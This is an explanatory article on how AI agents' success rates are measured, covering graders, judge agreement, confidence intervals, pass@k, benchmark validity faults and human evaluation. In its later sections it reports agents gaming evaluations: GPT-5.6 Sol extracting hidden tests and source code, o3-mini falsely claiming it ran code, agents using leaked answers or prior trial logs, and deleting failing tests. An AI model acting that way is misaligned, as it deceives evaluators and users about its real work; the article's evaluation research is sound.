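# Measuring how often AI agents succeed: success criteria, human evaluation and thresholds such as 85 percent

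## What an agent's success rate measures

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, such as by searching the web, filling in forms, running code or changing a database. It works through many such steps with little supervision, then stops and reports back. Its success rate is the share of its attempts that achieve what the user asked for. Developers use this rate to compare agents and to decide whether one is ready for customers, and they sometimes set a minimum, such as 85 percent. The rate depends not only on the agent but also on which tasks it gets, the circumstances it works in, the rule for counting an attempt as a success, and who applies that rule.

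### Tasks, trials and verdicts

Suppose someone asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Chicago next Friday, with one checked bag. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would call this request, together with its inputs and success criteria, a task, and each attempt at it a trial. A language model's output varies from run to run, so a second trial may go differently. The guide defines the transcript as the full record of a trial, including every message, search, tool call and intermediate result, and the outcome as the state of affairs when the trial ends. The agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

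A grader is whatever scores the trial. It can be a person, called a human evaluator, or an automatic judge, such as a few lines of code that look up the reservation or a language model that reads the transcript. If a task has several graders, the designer has to choose how to combine their scores, for instance by requiring every grader to pass the trial or by setting a minimum weighted total. Once every trial has a verdict of pass or fail, the success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of trials. An agent that completes 40 bookings in 50 trials has a success rate of 80 percent.

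### Four choices behind a rate

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define an agent's overall success rate as the average of its probabilities of success across a population of tasks, with each task weighted by how often it comes up. Each probability applies only to a fixed setup (the model, the software around it, the environment) and a fixed grader. In their example, an agent succeeds 20 percent of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the work, and 80 percent of the time on a task that makes up the rest. Its rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35 percent. If the two proportions were swapped, the rate would rise to 65 percent even though the agent had not improved.

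A rate therefore has a definite meaning only when its author states the population of tasks, the conditions, the success criterion and the judge.

An agent's success rate can depend heavily on which tasks it is given. For *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues built a simple web agent that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51 percent of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager, a popular test of web agents, and 22 percent of 100 tasks sampled from their own test, which has more varied and realistic tasks.

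Test conditions include the tools the agent has, the time it is allowed, and what happens when something outside its control breaks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 trials each, counts a trial as failed when an outside service or the test system itself returns an error. This rule is defensible, since a customer whose booking fails in a server timeout still has no ticket. But a team that discarded and reran such trials would probably report a higher rate for the same agent.

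Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested customer-service agents for a shop and an airline by comparing the final database with the one correct end state and checking that the agent's replies contained the required information. They concede that passing may not be enough for real success, since an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by issuing a return without first getting the customer's confirmation. The opposite error also occurs. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from the benchmark's successor that Claude Opus 4.5, an older model of the company's, failed by the written criterion because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen.

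An agent's measured success rate can change with the judge, even when the trials stay the same. Xue and colleagues ran OpenAI's Operator, a web agent from early 2025, on 300 tasks. At least two people labelled each trial, and a third settled conflicts. Their labels gave Operator a success rate of 61.3 percent. The rate was 71.8 percent with an automatic judge built on the model GPT-4o, and 58.3 percent when the same judging procedure used o4-mini instead.

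### Behaviour rates and realistic rates

A behaviour rate is the share of trials in which an agent shows a stated behaviour, such as completing a booking, adding unwanted travel insurance or reporting a reservation that does not exist. The success rate is the behaviour rate for success.

A realistic rate is the one that would hold on the tasks and under the conditions of actual use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, argue that most tests before a model's release give limited evidence of how often an undesired behaviour will occur afterwards, partly because evaluators choose prompts for their difficulty or severity. They took real past conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and compared the resulting rates with those they measured after release. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting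 model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. For one behaviour, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the rate in use was 35.2. Even when the tasks and conditions come from real use, the measured rate still depends on the choice of judge. Both numbers came from an automatic judge with fixed instructions, and Williams and colleagues describe their rates as the output of that procedure, which may be imperfect.

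### Comparing a judge with a reference

An invented example shows how a judge's mistakes affect a success rate. A booking agent attempts 300 different tasks, with one trial for each. People review all 300 trials and pass 90. The analyst treats their verdicts as correct, so these are the reference verdicts. An automatic judge then reviews the same trials. It passes 75 of the 90 that people passed and 24 of the 210 that people failed.

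| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| People fail | 24 | 186 | 210 |
| Total | 99 | 201 | 300 |

The true rate, meaning the rate according to the reference, is 90 out of 300, or 30 percent. The judged rate is 99 out of 300, or 33 percent. The judge got 39 trials wrong, but the two rates are close because the 24 trials it wrongly passed and the 15 it wrongly failed mostly cancel out. This also happens with real data. For SeeAct, another agent in the study by Xue and colleagues, the success rate was 30.7 percent according to people and 30.0 percent according to the o4-mini judge, although they disagreed on about one trial in seven.

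The agreement rate is the share of trials on which the judge and people give the same verdict. Both gave a pass on 75 trials and a fail on 186, so they agreed on 261 of 300, or 87 percent.

False acceptance means passing a trial that failed by the reference. The judge did this in 24 of the 210 failed trials, or 11.4 percent. False rejection means failing a trial that succeeded, which the judge did in 15 of 90 cases, or 16.7 percent. An analyst who knows both error rates can use them to estimate the true success rate from a judged one. The chance that a given pass is wrong is higher than the false acceptance rate, at 24 out of 99, or about 24 percent. This is because the agent fails more than twice as often as it succeeds, so the judge has many more failures to pass by mistake than successes to pass correctly.

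Agreement of 87 percent sounds better than it is. A judge that failed every trial without looking would agree with people on 70 percent of these trials, and on 95 percent if the agent succeeded only one time in twenty. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, make the same point about medical tests: where one result is rare, agreement on the common result dominates the total. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

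kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often people and the judge would agree if each gave verdicts at random but kept their own pass rates of 30 and 33 percent. Both would pass a trial 0.30 × 0.33 = 9.9 percent of the time, and both would fail it 0.70 × 0.67 = 46.9 percent of the time, for a total of 56.8 percent. Kappa is (0.87 − 0.568) / (1 − 0.568), or about 0.70. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge that fails everything scores 0.

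Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. By chance alone, the judge and the people would disagree on 43.2 percent of the trials. They actually disagree on 13 percent, about 0.30 times the chance rate, and kappa is 1 minus that ratio, or about 0.70. The same agreement rate can give a much lower kappa. If the people and the judge each passed only 10 percent of trials and still agreed on 87 percent, kappa would be 0.28.

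### How precise a rate is

The 300 tasks are a sample, and another 300 would have given a somewhat different rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the standard way to express this uncertainty. For a proportion p measured on n independent tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.30 and n = 300, it is 2.6 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, here from about 25 to 35 percent. If researchers repeatedly drew fresh samples of 300 tasks and computed an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the rate for the whole population of tasks. With the same measured rate on only 30 tasks, the interval would run from roughly 14 to 46 percent.

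The interval accounts only for sampling error. A lenient judge or an unrepresentative set of tasks shifts the whole interval, and a larger sample does not correct this.

The formula also assumes that every trial is of a different task. Running the same Boston booking ten times shows how reliably the agent makes that booking, but very little about hotel changes or refunds. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of variation. For M tasks with N trials each,

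variance of the measured rate = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M

Running more trials per task reduces only the error in the success rate that comes from variation between trials of the same task, while adding tasks also reduces the error that comes from differences between tasks. In one simulation of 20 tasks with 20 trials each, treating all 400 trials as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure is 7.3.

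Miller considers a case where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. Running two trials per task instead of one cuts the variance by a third, running four cuts it by half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds. On the same assumption, 30 tasks with ten trials each give twice the standard error of 300 tasks with one trial each. Similar tasks cause a milder version of the problem. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share one passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he allowed for the grouping.

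All this applies to estimating a success rate for a wider population of tasks. If the agent will do only the 30 tasks on the list, an evaluator can measure its success rate on them as precisely as needed by repeating them enough times.

### One success in several tries, or success every time

Repeated trials also show how consistent an agent is, which a single average doesn't show. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials of the same task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k. The two measures are equal for one trial, and the difference between them grows as k increases. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of trials. Its chance of succeeding in all three of three trials is 0.75³, or about 42 percent, while its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98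 percent. Even an agent that succeeds in 85 percent of trials has only about a 61 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row.

The right measure depends on the use. A programmer who can test five candidate fixes and keep the one that works may be content with a high pass@5. An airline's customers each expect their own booking to go through, so the airline needs a high pass^k.

Both measures must be calculated for each task and then averaged. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 percent of the shop tasks in τ-bench on a single try and on about 25 percent in all eight of eight tries. If every task had carried the same 61 percent chance, the figure for all eight tries would have been about 2 percent. The actual figure was far higher because the agent completed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work in several stages.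 On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three tries on 54.2 percent and all three times on 31.2 percent. In three tries, it therefore succeeded every time on 15 tasks, sometimes on 11, and never on 22.

Training can raise an agent's single-try success rate without measurably raising its chance of succeeding at least once in several tries. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model, Qwen-3.8-27b, with a version further trained by trial and reward, on five kinds of business task. The training raised the single-try success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the kind of task. When they measured how often each version succeeded at least once in five tries, or in twenty, they could not distinguish the difference from zero. They took this as a sign that the training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve.

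## How success is defined for an agent task

For the flight from Boston to Chicago, success could mean that the airline's database contains a reservation, that the agent's reply gives the correct price, or that the traveller is content with the booking. A single trial can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

### Kinds of criterion

One way to define success is to specify the state the environment must be in when the trial ends and have a script check for it. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, does this for tasks that change something. Anthropic explains that after an online order, the script looks for the order in the shop's own records.

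*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways that comparing end states can go wrong. The designer's list of acceptable states may leave out a valid one, so a correct result fails. The script may check only the records that should change and miss a second booking that nobody asked for. Or the required state may be so simple that an agent can reach it by accident. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts must write a separate script for every task, and that scripts work poorly for open-ended tasks and tasks with several valid solutions.

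For programming tasks, the criterion is usually a set of tests that the agent's code must pass. SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problem reports from Python projects, accepts a repair if the failing tests now pass and the other tests still do. But tests cover only the situations their writers thought of. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with fuzz testing, in which a program feeds random inputs to the agent's code and compares the results with those of a correct version. For example, the function relu returns zero for every negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If all the test inputs were negative, code that always returns zero would pass. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, had a similar fault because its random inputs varied in value but never in shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of correct programs by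 about 31 percentage points.

When the task is to find something out, the designer can write down the right answer and compare the agent's reply with it. An exact comparison rejects correct answers written in a different form. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader marked 96.12 wrong when the listed answer was 96.124991…. Its score rose to 95 percent after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and also ran the model in less restrictive software. A looser rule, which passes any reply that contains the right answer, may accept "not Tuesday" when the answer is Tuesday, and it lets an agent pass by listing every possibility. In τ-bench, the test of shop and airline agents, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass 2 percent of the airline tasks and 3.6 percent of the shop tasks by copying out the whole database.

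A rubric divides a task into parts and gives points for each. Anthropic recommends such partial credit for tasks with several components: a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to issue the refund, has done better than one that fails immediately. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built an automatic judge for web agents that scores a trial as

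score = points earned / points available,

where only the parts that apply count. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones when the shop has no organic ones, the second part applies only when the first is impossible.

Rosset and colleagues found that rubrics written by language models had recurring faults. The models added requirements the user never stated, so agents that had done everything asked of them scored lower. When one part of a rubric depended on another, agents lost points several times for a single early mistake. A model that wrote the rubric and scored the trial in one step tended to tailor the requirements to what the agent had done, so the researchers' system writes the rubric before it looks at the trial.

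Even a well-made rubric can give a high score to a failed task. If a rubric for booking a flight gives two of its ten points for payment, an agent that chooses the right flight and enters every detail but never pays will score 80 percent, even though the traveller has no ticket.

The last option is acceptance by the user or client. Rosset and colleagues approximate it by asking whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume this user cares about the main purpose of the request and forgives small things such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not an extra warranty that the agent bought unasked. They acknowledge that real users differ. Someone who asks where NeurIPS 2025 is taking place may or may not mind if the answer omits its secondary venue in Mexico City.

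Users can also accept an agent's work by mistake, since they may not know that the agent never checked a plausible answer. Companies can't read a success rate directly from user feedback. Anthropic notes that this feedback is sparse, comes from people who chose to respond, and leans towards severe problems.

### What makes a criterion valid

Zhu and colleagues trace faults like these to violations of two conditions. Outcome validity means that a trial passes if and only if the agent did the task. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure. A task violates task validity if it has an unintended shortcut or if nobody could complete it as described.

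It is easy to create tasks by accident that agents fail because the task itself is flawed. In OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section no longer worked properly because the websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues calculate that this lowered one agent's success rate in that section by 28 percentage points. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, whose instructions were to reach a stated score but whose grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions and stopped at the stated score failed.

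The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues drew up after reviewing 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, turns the two conditions into individual checks. For task validity, the designer should:

- state which versions of the tools the agent must use, and make sure that outside services are available;
- clear away everything that earlier trials left behind;
- keep the correct answers out of the agent's reach;
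- freeze the environment, so that the task stays the same over time;
- verify the answers and the set-up, ideally with a program that solves the task automatically;
- look for odd results in a pilot run.

An agent may fail easy tasks because they are impossible to complete, or succeed only on hard tasks because it has found a shortcut. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. Clearing up between trials also matters, because in some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of changes from previous trials.

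The checks for outcome validity depend on the kind of criterion. For example, designers who use tests should have people verify them and should measure how much of the code the tests run. Those who use a language model as a judge should show how accurate and consistent it is. A third group of checks covers reporting, which includes publishing the data, estimating the effect of known faults, and comparing agents with suitable baselines.

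When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks in 2025, seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The number of failed checks doesn't show how wrong a success rate is, because every check counts equally. A single fault in SWE-Lancer, a set of software jobs, would have let an agent score 100 percent without doing any of the jobs, by overwriting the test files.

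Their best-known finding is that an agent that returns empty replies succeeds on 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35 percent that an agent built on GPT-4o achieved. Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. These tasks make up 38 percent of the airline set and 6 percent of the shop set. The agent should refuse them, so the criterion requires that the database stay unchanged. It therefore cannot distinguish an agent that looked up the booking, read the rules and refused from one that did nothing.

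One remedy would be to also require the agent to tell the customer the correct reason. Another is to run a do-nothing agent on every new benchmark and publish its score, so readers know how much of a success rate an agent can get without doing any work.

Correct answers can also reach an agent through the software around the model. The maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a public ranking of agents on these tasks, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's built-in examples included tasks from the test.

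Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can attack websites. One of its graders looked for a certain command in a database log, but the command could appear there without having run. This flaw alone inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. A more recent benchmark, *Automating ML for Science* (2026), applied the checklist from the start. Its agents try to improve on published machine-learning results and cannot access the data used to score them. A separate agent computes the score with standard code, and another reads every transcript for signs of gaming.

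### Outcome and process

Reading transcripts for signs of gaming means judging how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. Anthropic generally advises test designers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took. It found that checking for particular tool calls in a particular order made tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee.

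An outcome, however, depends partly on things the agent doesn't control. Rosset and colleagues give each trial separate verdicts for process and outcome. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the shop requires a password the user never supplied gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. Agents also lose no process marks when goods are sold out or businesses are closed, but they do lose marks for choosing the wrong product, giving up after one attempt or falsely claiming success.

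Process and outcome success rates can differ widely. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, passed 63.5 percent of trials on process and 39.9 percent on outcome. Both figures come from the researchers' own automatic judge, so they include its mistakes. Developers can use the process figure to find what to fix, but customers need the outcome figure to know how often the agent will complete the task.

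A rubric written in advance cannot list everything an agent might do wrong, so the judge reviews the trial again for unrequested side effects, such as an added warranty. These almost always make the outcome a failure, but they lower the process score only partly, depending on how serious they are.

Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* that in fields such as medicine, law and finance, a correct answer is not enough if the agent skipped a required step, relied on outdated knowledge or faked its use of a tool. Such an agent may be right by luck, and when it is wrong, nobody can trace the error. The researchers propose a compliance score, which is the share of yes-or-no questions about the process that a judge answers yes, with riskier steps weighted more heavily.

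One of their tasks asks how many points all the Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in a certain race. GPT-4.1 found the right answer but scored 84 out of 100 for compliance with the procedure, because it added up the drivers' points itself instead of running code as required. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for compliance but got the answer wrong. o3-mini skipped the race calendar, made up the next race and falsely reported running code for the final sum. It scored 25 and also failed the task.

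This was a small study of 20 tasks and three models from early 2025, but it shows that an agent can follow the required process and get the wrong outcome, or get the right outcome without following the process. It also illustrates the objection to process scores. GPT-4.1 skipped a required step but added a handful of numbers correctly, and a user who wanted the total would hardly mind how it did so. Gritta and colleagues reply that the step was mandatory, whether or not it should have been. That justifies penalising the agent if the user or the law requires the step. If only the test's designer requires it, the score partly measures how closely the agent follows one person's idea of the right method.

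*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by specifying what information an agent must find but not how to find it. For a question about a product protection plan, the agent must have seen the plan's name, price, accident cover and warranty terms, but it can find them on any page. Two people independently wrote such requirements for 50 tasks and agreed on the full set for 48 of them, so the requirements do not seem to depend much on who writes them.

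The researchers then applied three increasingly strict criteria to the same trials. Task success requires an answer that appears to meet the request. Evidence success also requires that the agent saw the necessary information, and grounded success adds the requirement that this information supports the main claims in the answer. On the 70 English-language tasks, an agent built on Google's Gemini achieved 87 percent task success, 70 percent evidence success and 56 percent grounded success.

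In one failure, the agent had to report what the medical website WebMD says about burnout. It gave a confident summary, but it had reached only a page of loosely related search results, and the statement it attributed to WebMD never appeared on its screen. An automatic judge applied the criteria. Three people reviewed all 27 Gemini trials that the judge had marked as appearing successful but lacking evidence, and all three agreed with it on 25.

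Nam and colleagues concede that their strictest criterion may be unfair to answers that combine what the agent saw with reasonable common sense. Evaluators can also disagree about what evidence is enough. In one case, a human evaluator accepted an answer based on search results, while two of the automatic judges required the agent to open the city's own page of alerts. But even a correct answer from memory is a guess when it concerns prices, opening hours or anything else that changes. Checking is then part of the task, and requiring it doesn't prevent an agent from finding a better route.

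### Four hard cases

In a τ²-bench task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed, a customer wants to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's policy forbids. The expected response is a refusal. But the policy lets passengers change their cabin class, and tickets in higher classes allow flight changes, so the model upgraded the booking and then changed the flights. Anthropic called this solution legitimate in its launch announcement, as quoted in the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025). The company's longer technical report, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes another loophole, in which the model treated cancelling and rebooking as different from modifying.

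The customer got the change, and each step followed the written policy, but the airline presumably wanted to prevent such changes altogether. Whether the trial succeeded depends on whether the agent should follow the policy's wording or its purpose, which was not specified in the task. By Anthropic's own test, a task is good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which seems unlikely here. The fault therefore lies mainly in the task. The technical report supports this reading, because the model stopped using the loophole when the policy was rewritten to state explicitly that every route to a change was meant to be ruled out. With that wording, an airline could fairly count any further use of the loophole as a failure.

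Suppose a task asks an agent to save a photograph of Mount Hua in China under the mountain's name. The agent saves the right picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", and the script rejects it because it checks for another spelling. If the request gave an exact file name, the rejection is correct, since another program may depend on that name. Zhu and colleagues likewise count not following a stated format as a real failure. If the request left the name open, the agent did the task and the criterion is wrong. The designer should either accept the usual spellings or state the required one. Cui and colleagues found that the scripts of a revised version of OSWorld reject some trials that people accept.

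If an agent completes every field of a visa application and reports that it has applied, but never presses the submit button, it has failed by the end state because the visa office has no application. A rubric might still award most of the points, and a person who looks at the last screenshot might pass the trial. Cui and colleagues stress that the decisive evidence may not be visible on the screen, which makes such trials hard even for human evaluators to judge. Their automatic judge starts with the final screenshot and goes back to earlier ones if needed. If those are not enough, it inspects the system itself, for instance by opening the page that lists the user's orders. The verdict also depends on the request. If the user asked for a draft to check, the agent was right to leave the form unsent, and sending it would have been a harmful side effect.

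An agent can pass a test by taking the correct answer from a file it was not supposed to open. Gritta and colleagues saw a version of this, in which agents retrieved leaked answers to test questions from the internet. Comparing the agent's answer with a reference answer cannot detect the shortcut, because the answer is correct. In the airline loophole, by contrast, the written rules allowed each step and the customer would really have received the new flight. A user with a new question has no answer file, so passing a test this way is weak evidence of how the agent would do in real use. Other shortcuts are possible in real work too. For example, an agent might delete a failing test without repairing the program, which leaves the user with work that only looks finished.

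### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result

Deciding how to score a forbidden shortcut is harder than deciding that it should not count as a success, and the choice can change a result greatly. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete the task.

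METR defines cheating as improving results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On its standard agent software, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

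METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same data:

| Treatment of cheating trials | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds without cheating three times, fails without cheating three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30 percent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50 percent if those attempts are excluded, and 70 percent if they count as successes. A time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 percent, so a model that cheats on many long tasks can have a very different horizon under each rule.

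METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is how often the model does the task as set. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, under this rule, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case the rule underestimates its ability. Any cheating that the evaluators miss also still counts as success.

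Counting cheating as success can instead overstate a model's ability, because finding the answer in hidden source code doesn't show that the model can do many hours of programming. The resulting estimate is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

Excluding the trials in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining trials may also be unrepresentative, because if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the exclusion removes many trials it would probably have failed and makes it look more capable.

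METR therefore does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Each confidence interval assumes that a particular way of treating the cheating is right, so it leaves out the uncertainty about that choice. METR adds that the amount of cheating may depend on the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of the tasks, so different instructions might have produced different figures.

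METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol's ability from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

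## How human evaluators judge agent work and how far they agree

A script can check whether a reservation exists, but people usually have to judge whether a logo is good enough to print or whether a legal memo covers the right points. Developers also test automatic judges against human verdicts, so mistakes in those verdicts can make an automatic judge look better or worse than it is.

### Designing the evaluation

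Crowd workers, hired through platforms for short online tasks, are cheap and numerous. They can tell whether an agent booked the right flight, but they may also approve a tax return because it looks tidy. Experts are more likely to catch the wrong figure, but they cost more and may reject work over points of craft the client would never notice. Clients know what the work is for, but few have time to judge hundreds of trials. Sometimes an organisation can act as its own client, as when METR had the maintainers of software projects review agents' code. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

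Evaluators also need to see enough of the work to judge it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project that called for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. An evaluator who saw only the picture would probably have passed the work. Showing evaluators the agent's own account of its work can help them find the evidence, but it may also persuade them that a failed trial succeeded.

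Evaluators who know that an AI did the work may mark it down out of distrust, or forgive faults because they expected worse. Not telling evaluators whether a person or an AI did the work guards against both biases.

The question evaluators are asked also matters. If they are asked which of two pieces of work is better, a strict evaluator and a lenient one can still give the same answer, but that answer doesn't show whether either piece is good enough to use. Asking whether the work is acceptable gives a success rate directly, but each evaluator then has to decide what counts as acceptable. A detailed rubric leaves less to their judgment. However, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, found in preliminary tests that rubrics often missed failures in design work, because a piece could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

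Using several evaluators guards against one evaluator's mistakes. Suppose each gives the wrong verdict on 10 percent of trials, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is wrong only when at least two are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent of the time. If all three make the same mistake, for instance because nobody opens the 3D file, a majority vote doesn't correct it.

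When evaluators disagree, researchers can take a majority vote, average the verdicts, ask another person to decide, or have the evaluators talk it over. Voting limits the influence of one careless or domineering evaluator. But if only one of the three evaluators opens the 3D file and finds the fault, the other two will outvote that person. Discussion would probably prevent that mistake, though the most confident person might win the argument.

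### GDPval: which piece of work is better?

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a study from OpenAI, compared AI models with professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average. The researchers used human evaluators on 220 of the tasks, as follows:

1. A professional writes a task based on real work and supplies a finished piece of work for it, such as a spreadsheet or a report.
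2. Each AI model does the task three times.
3. An expert in the same occupation receives the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, ranks them and explains the ranking. One comparison takes over an hour on average.
4. Three experts grade each of the model's three attempts, which gives nine comparisons per task for each model.
5. The researchers calculate how often experts rated the model's work as better than the professional's or as good.

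The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6 percent. This result is for 2025 models, and it isn't a success rate in the usual sense because nobody asked whether a client would have accepted the work.

The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. An expert who recognised these habits could have guessed which piece came from an AI.

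Two experts who graded the same piece of work agreed 70.8 percent of the time, by a measure that gives partial credit. Each verdict counts as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

averaged over all pairs. If one expert sees a tie and the other a clear winner, they score half a point. An automatic grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7 percent of the time on the same measure.

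Two experts who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree 50 percent of the time, so the figures of 71 percent for the experts and 66 percent for the grader should be compared with that baseline. On a scale like kappa's, where 50 percent agreement counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, the experts score about 0.42 and the grader about 0.31, which is about a quarter lower. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less suitable because their scores are ordered, with a tie ranked between the two preferences. However, weighted versions of kappa can handle ordered scores and would have made the comparison easier to interpret.

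Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work the experts could more easily tell apart from a professional's. As models improve, evaluators have to make finer distinctions, so they are likely to agree less often even if they are just as careful.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index, or RLI, uses 240 freelance projects, such as animated advertisements, building plans and 3D models of jewellery. Professionals had already completed them, taking a median of 11.5 hours. Mazeika and colleagues judge an agent's work on each project in this way:

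1. The agent receives the client's brief and input files, along with a list of the file formats that evaluators can open.
2. A trained evaluator reads the brief and looks through the professional's finished work.
3. The evaluator inspects the agent's work for up to about 20 minutes, and stops early if it has a flaw that makes it unusable.
4. The evaluator gives a score from 1 to 3 with a written reason. A 1 means that a reasonable client would not accept the work. A 2 means that the client would accept it and that it meets the brief as well as the professional's work does. A 3 means that it is also better overall.
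5. Three people evaluate the work independently, and the majority decides.

The automation rate, the share of projects that score 2 or 3, is a success rate whose criterion is acceptance by an imagined client. Evaluators judge as this client would so that their own tastes matter less. They also make allowances for flaws that the original client tolerated, so they don't penalize an agent for omitting a minor component that the professional's work also lacks.

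Unlike GDPval's experts, these evaluators know which piece is the AI's. Their training covers typical AI faults, such as garbled text in images or a house that changes shape between views. This helps them find real faults quickly, but it may also make them suspicious of work they would accept from a person. Giving them professionals' work labelled as an agent's could test this. METR does something similar with its golden baseline, the share of previously accepted human work that evaluators accept when they review it again.

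An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average. In 2025 that was often long enough, because many faults were obvious. Thirty-six percent of the agents' submissions were incomplete, and 18 percent had corrupt or empty files. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer, and evaluators to agree less often, as the agents' work improves.

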